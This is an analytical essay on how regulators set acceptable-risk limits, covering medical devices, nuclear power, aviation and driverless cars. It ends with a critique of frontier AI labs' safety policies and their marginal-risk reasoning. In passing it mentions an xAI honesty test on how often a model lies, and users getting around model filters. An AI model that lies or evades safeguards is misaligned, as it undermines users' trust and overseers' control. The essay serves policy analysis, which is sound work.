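A regulator that relaxes a standard after seeing the results may seem to be fitting the standard to the results. The survey partly weakens that objection because its questions were about hypothetical devices, not the Maestro. It would have weakened it more if the researchers had used the survey to set the trial's weight-loss goals in advance, which was one of its original purposes. The implant later went off the market.

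### What the FDA does with preferences now

The FDA issued its current guidance, *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle*, on 30 March 2026 to replace a 2016 version. Companies don't have to submit preference studies, and the guidance binds neither them nor the agency. The 2016 version dealt mainly with the decision to let a device onto the market, while the new one also covers earlier stages, such as permission to begin a trial, and later ones, such as enforcement. It has only minor changes from a 2024 draft, according to *FDA finalizes guidance on patient preference information for devices*, from the trade publication RAPS.

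Patients' preferences have sometimes led the FDA to allow more risk. Home dialysis can go wrong in rare but serious ways, so patients used to need a trained partner with them. According to the FDA's *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making*, some patients in a company's study said they would accept the danger to do it alone, and this helped persuade the agency to expand the machine's approved uses. In a training talk on the new guidance, an FDA economist said that other studies had helped establish how effective a new treatment would need to be.

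Such cases were still rare by 2020, when *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* counted five completed decisions that had included preference evidence. It attributed this to uncertainty about how to design the studies and a lack of agreed methods. Researchers have continued to run preference studies. Wilson, Garibaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences for Attachment Devices for Individuals with Lower-Limb Loss*, used a discrete-choice experiment to inform regulators about patients' preferences among ways of attaching artificial legs.

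*A Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Regarding Benefits and Risks* (Ho, Saha and colleagues, 2016) describes evidence about patients' preferences as most useful when a decision is close, or when patients accept more or less risk than doctors and regulators expect. This evidence can't replace evidence that a device is safe and works. The FDA won't approve a device unless its benefits outweigh its risks for at least one group that the agency can define, however much some patients want it.

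### An eye test with fixed error limits

A regulator can also agree on acceptable error rates with a company before testing begins. IDx-DR, an AI system that the FDA authorised in April 2018, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. A nurse or assistant takes the pictures in an ordinary clinic. The software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in a year, and no doctor has to interpret the images.

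The company tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics and could analyse the results for 819 of them. Before the trial, it had set a goal of at least 85% for sensitivity, the share of people with more than mild disease whom the software refers. The goal for specificity, the share of people without such disease whom the software clears, was 82.5%. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The margin of error for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the goal.

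The researchers treated sensitivity as a matter of patient safety, because a person the software wrongly clears may go untreated. Specificity determines how many people see a specialist needlessly. To defend the system's performance, the researchers cited earlier studies in which eye doctors examining patients had found only between a third and three-quarters of cases. Many people with diabetes also skip their yearly eye examination, and a test at their usual clinic could reach some of them. The researchers therefore justified the error limits by comparing the system with existing care rather than by surveying patients.

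Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 have the disease. Software that barely met both goals would miss 15 of them and needlessly refer about 158 people without the disease. Using it is better than referring nobody if a missed case is at least twice as bad as a needless referral, and better than referring everybody if a missed case is less than about 50 times as bad. Patients could therefore disagree widely about how much worse a missed case is and still be glad of the test. At its trial error rates, the software would miss 13 people and needlessly refer about 84.

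A patient whose disease is missed may also have another chance to be diagnosed a year later, since the disease usually develops slowly. That makes a 13% miss rate easier to accept than it would be for sepsis.

### Who judges the errors of medical AI

The FDA has not set a general minimum accuracy for AI devices. In draft guidance published in January 2025, it asks companies to report how a device performs for different groups of patients, how certain those figures are, and how they will monitor the device for problems after sale. Each company proposes the level of performance that is good enough for its product, and the agency decides whether it agrees.

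AI software can change after approval, and the FDA has given companies more responsibility for checking those changes. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, a company can submit a plan describing future changes to its model, the tests it will run and the results each new version must achieve. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company itself judges whether each version meets the criteria, and it needs no new application to release one that does.

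The criteria have to cover both kinds of error. If a plan for an eye test required only that sensitivity stay above 85%, the company could meet that requirement by lowering the operating threshold, which would send many more healthy people to specialists.

A 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors from FDA review, as long as the doctor can check the reasoning and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, such as IDx-DR. Until the FDA revised its guidance in January 2026, software counted as a device if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

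For those programs, the vendor, the hospital and the doctor decide how much error is acceptable. The argument for this is that a doctor who can see the reasons for a recommendation can reject a bad one, and that adding poor options to a list helps nobody. But a busy doctor may just follow a single recommendation, and no regulator will have checked how often it is wrong. Relying on buyers to find out is risky, as Wong and colleagues' test of a sepsis model shows.

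### From patients to bystanders

The obesity survey showed that ordinary people can make consistent choices between complicated risks, and the dialysis case shows that their answers can help change what a regulator allows. Researchers could use the same method with people exposed to AI systems. For example, they might ask pedestrians to choose between two fleets of driverless cars, one of which causes fewer serious crashes but often blocks the road.

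It is less clear how a regulator could use the answers, because device regulators, like drug regulators, rely on patients being able to refuse. MDIC describes a hypothetical device whose benefits outweigh its risks for only 12% of patients, based on how each patient weighs the two. The FDA could still approve it for that minority, as long as patients and doctors have enough information to choose well. The other 88% lose nothing because they can decline the operation.

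If a town allowed a fleet of driverless cars that only 12% of residents thought worth the danger, the other 88% would still have to share the streets with it. A regulator would need to combine the residents' answers somehow. If it set the limit at the median resident's maximum acceptable risk, half the town would face more risk than they were willing to accept. If it used the most cautious resident's answer, one person would have a veto. A discrete-choice experiment can measure how much the residents disagree, but not whose answer should set the limit.

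Every respondent in the obesity survey could also imagine losing weight. For a bystander with no use for the product, the minimum required benefit would have to be something else, such as safer roads or a payment.

Catastrophic risks from frontier models would be even harder to study in this way. A picture of 100 people makes a 1% chance of death easy to grasp, but a picture of a 1 in 100,000 chance would need 100,000 figures. Respondents would also be making choices about an event that nobody has experienced, whereas people with obesity know what living with the condition is like and have often tried to lose weight.

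## Numerical limits on risk to bystanders in nuclear power, aviation and driverless cars

People who live near a nuclear reactor, like the residents of that town, can't decline the risk. In 1986, the report of a public inquiry into a planned reactor at Sizewell recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's industrial safety regulator, publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. Until then, officials had mostly treated such figures as a matter for experts. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992.

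HSE started from the risks that British workers already ran. Hardly any large group of workers had a yearly chance of dying on the job above 1 in 1,000, so HSE made that the limit for workers. It thought the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower, which gave 1 in 10,000 a year from any one large plant. That also happened to be the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. HSE judged a risk of 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable, because it is roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home, which doesn't lead people to change how they live.

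Between those two figures, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, which means paying for any further precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of 1 in 50,000, and a new valve would halve it. Over 40 years, the valve would prevent 0.4 deaths on average, a benefit worth $4 million at the usual US figure of $10 million per death prevented. The operator would have to fit the valve if it cost $4 million, and probably if it cost somewhat more.

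HSE's later guide, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, extended this scheme to other industries. The scheme combines two principles that often conflict. Nobody should normally be exposed to a risk above the maximum, however much others benefit, and below the maximum the regulator compares costs with benefits. HSE admits that the maximum rarely matters in practice, because most industries keep risks well below it.

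HSE is stricter about some new risks than about existing ones. It adopted a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year as the benchmark for new nuclear power stations, partly because designers could achieve it. It also advises against most new housing where a nearby chemical plant would expose residents to a higher risk than this, since refusing permission costs much less than making an existing plant safer. The same reasoning would favour a stricter limit for an unreleased AI model than for one already in use.

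The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) policy statement *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants* (1986) says reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face. An average American had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal allows an added risk of 5 in 10 million. A second goal applies the same percentage to deaths from cancer. The NRC reasoned that such a small increase would give neighbours no special cause for concern. But a percentage limit rises with other risks, so it would allow a reactor to be twice as dangerous in a country where the rate of fatal accidents was twice as high.

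Both countries derived their limits from existing risks, much as Starr did, but surveys suggest that people don't accept every risk they live with. HSE partly answered this objection by inviting public comment on its figures and publishing the replies. It also wrote that the final judgement belongs to the people who bear the risk, not to experts alone.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

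A limit on each person's risk does not account for how many people are exposed. If a plant exposes each of 100 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, the expected toll is one death a century. If it exposes a million people to the same individual risk, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year.

HSE therefore added a separate limit for large accidents. It based the figure on Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames where a major accident could have harmed people living nearby. After safety improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE derived a general rule from that decision that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The basis for the rule is loose, because HSE's earlier account attached the same frequency to an accident with more than 1,500 casualties, a term that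 normally includes the injured, and because Canvey Island was an existing complex that would have been expensive to close.

HSE treats large accidents separately mainly because they can cause harm beyond deaths, such as making land unusable or damaging the economy for years. Radiation also frightens people more than most other dangers.

Britain is stricter still about nuclear accidents. In July 2026 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published a draft of its rules for inspectors, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. Under the draft, the risk of an accident that eventually kills 100 or more people is unacceptable above 1 in 100,000 a year. Below 1 in 10 million, inspectors should not ask for further improvements. For an accident that kills 100 people, the upper limit works out at 0.001 expected deaths a year, a tenth of the 0.01 allowed under the Canvey rule. Dutch guidelines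 for chemical plants become stricter as the number of deaths rises. They allow a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people, but only 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100.

There is now a dispute over who should set the British figures. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) criticised an overly conservative culture and recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. The government promised the UK Parliament an independent expert panel on how to interpret the existing framework. ONR (2026) intends to update its figures once the panel reports.

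The government also plans to revise the rule on how many people may live near a reactor, to give companies more choice of sites, and says the change will maintain public safety (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, 2026). Building a reactor beside a suburb instead of a village could expose many more people without changing each neighbour's risk, so only a limit on large accidents would reflect the difference.

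### One in a billion per flight hour

Aircraft designers work to a much lower limit. A failure that would destroy an airliner must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. An appendix to *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the figure to the certification of Concorde.

In the 1960s, British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that system failures should cause no more than one accident in 10 million hours. Because adding up every possible failure on an aircraft was impractical, they assumed that there were at most 100 catastrophic ones and divided the allowance equally:

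1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies to each type of failure rather than to the aircraft as a whole. A passenger who flies 50 hours a year on aircraft that only just meet the combined limit would have about a 5 in a million chance of dying from a system failure each year, assuming every such failure killed everybody on board. The FAA stresses that the figure is not a goal for the accident rate. The 94% of Australians who want AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation were probably thinking of the industry's safety record, which is better than this limit requires.

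Engineers calculate an aircraft's failure rate from the measured failure rates of its parts, because nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. If each of two independent systems fails once in 30,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in a billion. The calculation is wrong if one fault can disable both systems, so the FAA also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, be able to destroy the aircraft.

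This method would be hard to apply to AI. Two copies of a model share the same flaws, so one copy is a poor safeguard against the other. Even for conventional software, HSE wrote in 1992 that no one could justifiably claim a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 each time a reactor safety system was needed. British reactors therefore had to have a simpler backup that did not depend on a computer.

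### Applying the limits to AI

In nuclear power and aviation, governments usually define the acceptable level of risk and companies have to show that they meet it. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, contrast this with AI, where developers mostly govern themselves and their own policies contain no comparable numerical limits. They describe a limit of 1 in a million a year on large radioactive releases as an American requirement, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission only proposed it for study in 1986. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, also find that safety practices for frontier AI often depart from established risk management, in which an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk before analysing the risk.

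If AI has a yearly probability *q* of killing everyone, each person's yearly risk of death from it is also *q*. Under the British limits for individuals, *q* would be broadly acceptable up to 1 in a million and intolerable above 1 in 10,000.

The Canvey rule gives a very different answer. It allows 50 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, or 0.01 expected deaths. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an event that kills 8 billion people is

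*q* = 0.01 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 800 billion

or roughly one in a trillion. The table applies the other limits in the same way.

| Limit | Highest yearly probability of an event that kills everyone | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| British maximum for one person | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| British broadly acceptable level | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| US nuclear safety goal for accidents | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |
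| Canvey rule, in proportion | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |
| ONR's limit for large accidents, in proportion | 1 in 8 trillion | 0.001 |

The last two rows extend the rules far beyond their intended use, so the one-in-a-trillion figure is not British policy on AI or anything else. HSE says its criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

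The limits for individuals have the opposite weakness. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is 50 times the broadly acceptable level but within the British maximum, so under these limits AI would be tolerable as long as developers took every reasonable precaution. A risk at the maximum would mean about a 0.75% chance of extinction over 75 years. HSE set the maximum for people living near a plant, when almost everyone else would survive the worst accident.

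A limit of 1 in 10,000 on each person's yearly risk of death and a limit of 0.01 expected deaths a year are equivalent when 100 people are exposed. They diverge as that number grows, and for the whole world they differ by a factor of 80 million. A safety standard borrowed from another industry therefore doesn't settle how much extinction risk to allow until someone decides whether the number of people exposed should count.

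The acceptable risk also depends on the size of the benefit, and AI might contribute far more to the economy than a chemical complex does. If AI were worth as much as a million such complexes, and society would accept 0.01 expected deaths a year from each of them, the same ratio of deaths to benefit would allow AI a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in a million. This assumes that extinction is no worse than the same number of deaths spread over many separate accidents.

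The British limit for individuals also applies to each plant separately. If ten developers each created a yearly extinction risk of 1 in a million, everyone would face a total yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. When any of several companies could cause a catastrophe, a regulator would need to limit the total risk and divide that limit among the companies, as the Concorde officials divided theirs among types of failure.

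### Limits chosen by the people running the experiment

Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago part of the US atomic bomb project, reportedly chose a numerical limit for the risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who published an interview with him in 1959, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower, so the project continued.

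The story may not be accurate. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, later denied that the physicists had calculated any such probability, because they had concluded that ignition was impossible. If Compton used the limit, it allowed about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people. People in a country at war might have accepted that risk to defeat Germany and Japan, but those in neutral countries had much less reason to.

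Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, when a new particle collider was about to start running at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that it could create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that might convert ordinary matter it touched into more of itself. Two groups of physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions in space for billions of years without destroying the Moon or making stars explode. One group calculated from this that the chance of a catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million.

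Kent (2004), in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes*, objected that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone was not nearly as reassuring as it sounded, because with 6 billion people alive it meant up to 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious bound allowed 60,000. No laboratory could get permission for an ordinary experiment expected to kill 120 members of the public. Kent calculated that the yearly risk would have to be at most about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> to be consistent with existing policy on radiation hazards, even ignoring future generations.

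The physicists also had strong theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets couldn't form. Kent's criticism applies to the claim that the cosmic-ray evidence was enough by itself. Like Koessler and colleagues on AI, he recommended settling the acceptable risk well in advance. He also wanted the debate to include experts with no stake in the experiment.

A limit as low as one in a trillion also raises doubts about the calculation itself. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out that the argument behind a very small probability may contain a mistake. The true risk is

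P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed).

Suppose a safety argument puts the risk at one in a trillion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and the risk is really 1 in a million. The total risk is then about one in a billion, a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly help. A second argument that doesn't rely on the same assumptions would help much more, as the cosmic-ray evidence did for the collider. There is no comparable natural record for AI.

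### How safe a driverless car should be

Driverless cars are easier to regulate with numerical limits because human drivers provide a baseline and crashes are common enough to count. The dispute is over how much safer than human drivers they should be.

In the RAND report *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) argue for allowing driverless cars early. They modelled 500 scenarios for the United States and compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them at 10% saved more lives in nearly every scenario, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades. Even a small improvement prevents some deaths every year. If driverless cars did a tenth of American driving and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 400 of the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths. Cars already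 on the road can also improve faster.

The public seems to want a larger margin. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept a given frequency of traffic deaths, caused by either human drivers or driverless cars. Driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be equally tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than today's.

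Part of this demand may come from overconfidence. Most drivers think they are better than average, as Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) point out, so a car that is merely safer than average seems to them less safe than their own driving. This reasoning applies to someone deciding whether to ride in a driverless car. A pedestrian's risk depends on how other people drive, so the average driver is the right comparison for her, and a car that is 10% safer around pedestrians is a small improvement. She might still object more to being hit by a company's product than to being hit by a neighbour's mistake. RAND's calculation also assumes that the public would tolerate the early crashes. If those crashes led to a ban, starting early could increase deaths.

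Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets no numerical limit. It requires the government to write safety principles designed to ensure that driverless cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and make British roads safer overall. The average driver is less safe than a careful one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If careful drivers had half as many crashes per mile as the average, a car 10% safer than average would fail the British test, although it would pass RAND's and prevent some deaths.

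Waymo runs the largest American fleet of driverless taxis. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, which makes them between five and six times as safe by that measure. That seems to satisfy Liu and colleagues' lower requirement but not the hope for a hundredfold improvement.

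The evidence on deaths is much weaker. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would have had only three or four over the same distance, and a difference of one or two could be chance. Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

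A good overall safety figure can also hide a specific fault. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets.

The ban looks excessive if judged only by injury crashes, and it may have moved some passengers into cars with human drivers, who are more dangerous. But every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so a mistake one car makes at a road closure is likely to recur, and workers there have little protection from a car at freeway speed. California could act on these near misses before anyone was killed, and it kept most of the benefit of the service by limiting the ban to freeways.

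### When the total falls but some people face more risk

A safer driverless fleet will still kill some people whom human drivers would not have killed, much as the vaccine in the earlier example killed one child. The *ex ante* view allows the fleet if it lowers everyone's risk, as judged before anyone knows who will die.

A predictable shift of risk from one group to another is harder to justify. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 70 people in cars and 30 pedestrians each year, and driverless cars would kill 20 people in cars and 40 pedestrians. The total falls from 100 to 60, but walking becomes a third more dangerous. Most residents both ride and walk, so they may gain overall. A child who walks to school and seldom travels by car bears more risk and gets little in return. Hansson's rule, unlike a test based on total deaths, would require the city to give her a fairer arrangement.

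So far, Waymo's figures don't suggest such a shift. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, its researchers found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists than human drivers would have had. A shift could still occur with another company's cars, or if a developer tuned its software to brake less often because passengers dislike sudden stops. That change would reduce unnecessary braking (false positives) but injure more people outside the car when it failed to brake for them (false negatives).

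HSE has dealt with a similar problem in gas safety. In the late 1990s, the average yearly risk of death from gas in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the broadly acceptable level. But some landlords skipped cheap safety checks, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE took enforcement action against such landlords despite the low average risk.

A regulator of driverless cars could similarly require that no group of road users face more risk from them than from human drivers. Applied rigidly, this rule would block a car that saved 50 passengers a year but led to one more pedestrian death, and the families of those passengers would have a strong complaint. But the developer could often make the car comply, for example by slowing it down where people walk. The developer should have to try such changes before anyone asks pedestrians to accept a higher risk so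 that fewer people die overall.

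## What AI laboratories' written policies treat as acceptable risk

California could keep Waymo's cars off its freeways because the state sets their operating conditions, but the companies that build frontier models mostly set their own, in documents called frontier safety policies or frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI.

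At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to define the threshold at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that threshold. These promises were voluntary, and each company could choose its own threshold.

### From a threat to a decision

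In most of these policies, the company describes a threat and names the model ability that would make it realistic, called the capability threshold. It then lists the safeguards a model with that ability needs, and someone decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, sets a threshold for models that can significantly help someone with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. When a model reaches this threshold, Anthropic filters requests and replies, pays outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protects the model's weights from theft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether to go ahead.

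This process includes no probabilities. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Suppose that, without AI, the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people is 1 in 1,000. Someone who considers a 10% increase significant would allow an added risk of less than 1 in 10,000, or fewer than 1,000 expected deaths a year. Someone who considers only a doubling significant would allow ten times as much, and both could claim to be following the recommendation.

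The table compares how five companies word their tests. OpenAI's entry comes from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The last three entries come from 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*.

| Company | What makes the remaining risk acceptable | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust |
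| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind | The argument for safety is adequate for each critical capability the model has reached | A governance body inside the company |
| Meta | Safeguards have reduced the risk to a "moderate" level | Senior managers |
| xAI | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions, and lies less than half the time in a test of honesty | The company |

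OpenAI sets only part of a risk threshold. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm is acceptable. xAI gives numbers, but they measure how a model behaves in a test, not the chance that anyone gets hurt. If a model answered 1 in 20 forbidden questions at random, someone who asked 50 of them would have a 92% chance of getting at least one answer.

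OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified its safeguards for the Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI said that an upcoming model might have reached that level for hacking and that the company was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. A company that postpones writing its strictest rules may end up writing them when it already has a model it wants to release.

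### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic has changed its wording more openly than its rivals, and its changes show how a limit on risk can become a different kind of test. The first version of its policy committed the company to pause if a model's abilities advanced faster than its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic never gave a number for the acceptable level.

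The promise also had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain that the second version required only that a competitor be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also have lobbied the US government to act.

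Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, removed the promise to keep risks below acceptable levels and with it the implied promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called this its biggest change. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now a recommendation for the industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

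Anthropic now also publishes regular risk reports, in which it explains whether it believes that the benefits of its models to the world justify their risks. In one respect this is a better test than a developer's own profit, because it counts losses to outsiders. But it resembles the B / (B + L) rule for releasing a model and shares that rule's weaknesses. The acceptable risk depends on the developer's estimate of the benefit, and people who build a technology tend to think highly of its benefits. In the hypothetical release example, society's break-even probability was 0.1% for a benefit of $100 billion. If the developer believes that the benefit is $1 trillion, the acceptable risk rises to about 1%. Adding up benefits and losses also doesn't show whether the people at risk are the ones who gain.

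Britain's nuclear regulators also weigh costs against benefits, but only below a maximum level of risk that no benefit can justify exceeding. Anthropic's old promise resembled such a limit, though it gave no figure. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic weighs costs against benefits with no such limit.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members own no shares in the company and can elect directors. Explicit approval from the board and the trust is needed only if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. The officer interprets the policy, which presumably includes judging whether that role was major. The same two executives propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting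 the trust. Nobody who represents the wider public has a vote on any of these decisions.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could largely automate AI research or greatly speed it up. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make that argument, it would wait until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

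Neither promise applies to a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when outsiders most need protection and when a company loses most by stopping. The policy also doesn't oblige Anthropic to wait if it can't tell how careful its competitors are, because it then lacks strong evidence about them. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate, but this isn't a commitment that outsiders can hold it to.

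### Thresholds that move

Anthropic has also changed its capability thresholds. In March 2025 it had two for automated AI research, one for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher and one for a model that could dramatically speed up progress. Version 3.0 of its policy merged them into a single threshold, a model able to compress two years of progress into one. In version 3.1 Anthropic explained that this meant doubling the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of its researchers. For example, if computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, total progress is ninefold, and doubling the pace would make it 81-fold (9 × 9).

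Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy narrowed the threshold's meaning again. If AI tools doubled the pace of research but other factors slowed progress, leaving the overall rate unchanged, Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. It admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Some of these revisions are sensible corrections to vague wording. But a company that can redefine a threshold as its models approach it faces a temptation to weaken it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision does that or only clarifies the wording. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, eight days before first applying the standard to a model. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around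 the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument may be right, but the timing of the change made it harder to trust.

Version 3.4 was still current on Anthropic's website in early December 2026. The company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

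### The marginal-risk argument

Anthropic dropped the implied pause because, it argues, the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one company pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

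Suppose a careful company's models create a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and two less careful competitors' models create a 0.5% risk each. The total is about 1.1%. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 1%, so stopping achieves little. If its research and example were also lowering each competitor's risk by more than 0.05 percentage points, stopping would increase the total risk.

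The company's presence could instead increase its competitors' risk. If they hurry because they are afraid of losing to it, and this adds 0.1 percentage points to each one's risk, then the company could cut the total from 1.1% to 0.8% by stopping. The argument therefore depends on how the company influences the others, which nobody has measured well. The company making the judgement also has a financial interest in the answer.

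Other companies have similar clauses:

- OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.
- Google DeepMind says that some safeguards do society much less good unless all the relevant companies adopt them, and that its own adoption may depend on theirs.
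- Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that only matches what other tools can already do would not reach its highest threshold.

This reasoning causes trouble when every company uses it. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models with equally weak filters, and a terrorist needs only one of the models. The yearly risk of an attack is 2 in 1,000 if either model is on sale and zero if neither is. Each company can truthfully claim that its model adds nothing to the risk, yet together the companies are responsible for all of it. OpenAI's condition about the overall risk would not help, because neither company increases that risk by itself.

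A limit on marginal risk also does not cap total risk. Suppose every company refuses to add more than 0.5 in 1,000 to the existing yearly risk. If the risk starts at zero and each release adds the full amount, 20 releases bring it to 10 in 1,000 without any company breaking its own rule.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than a careless developer stops companies from undercutting one another. But it ties the standard to the least careful company, and being slightly safer than a developer with almost no safeguards gives people little protection.

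A fixed baseline avoids both problems. For its High threshold for biological weapons, OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic defines its threshold for novel weapons by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Against a fixed baseline, each of the two identical models adds the full 2 in 1,000, and neither company can use the other's model as an excuse. But OpenAI and Anthropic use these fixed dates only to determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold. When either company decides whether careless competitors justify weaker safeguards, the baseline is what those competitors are doing at the time.

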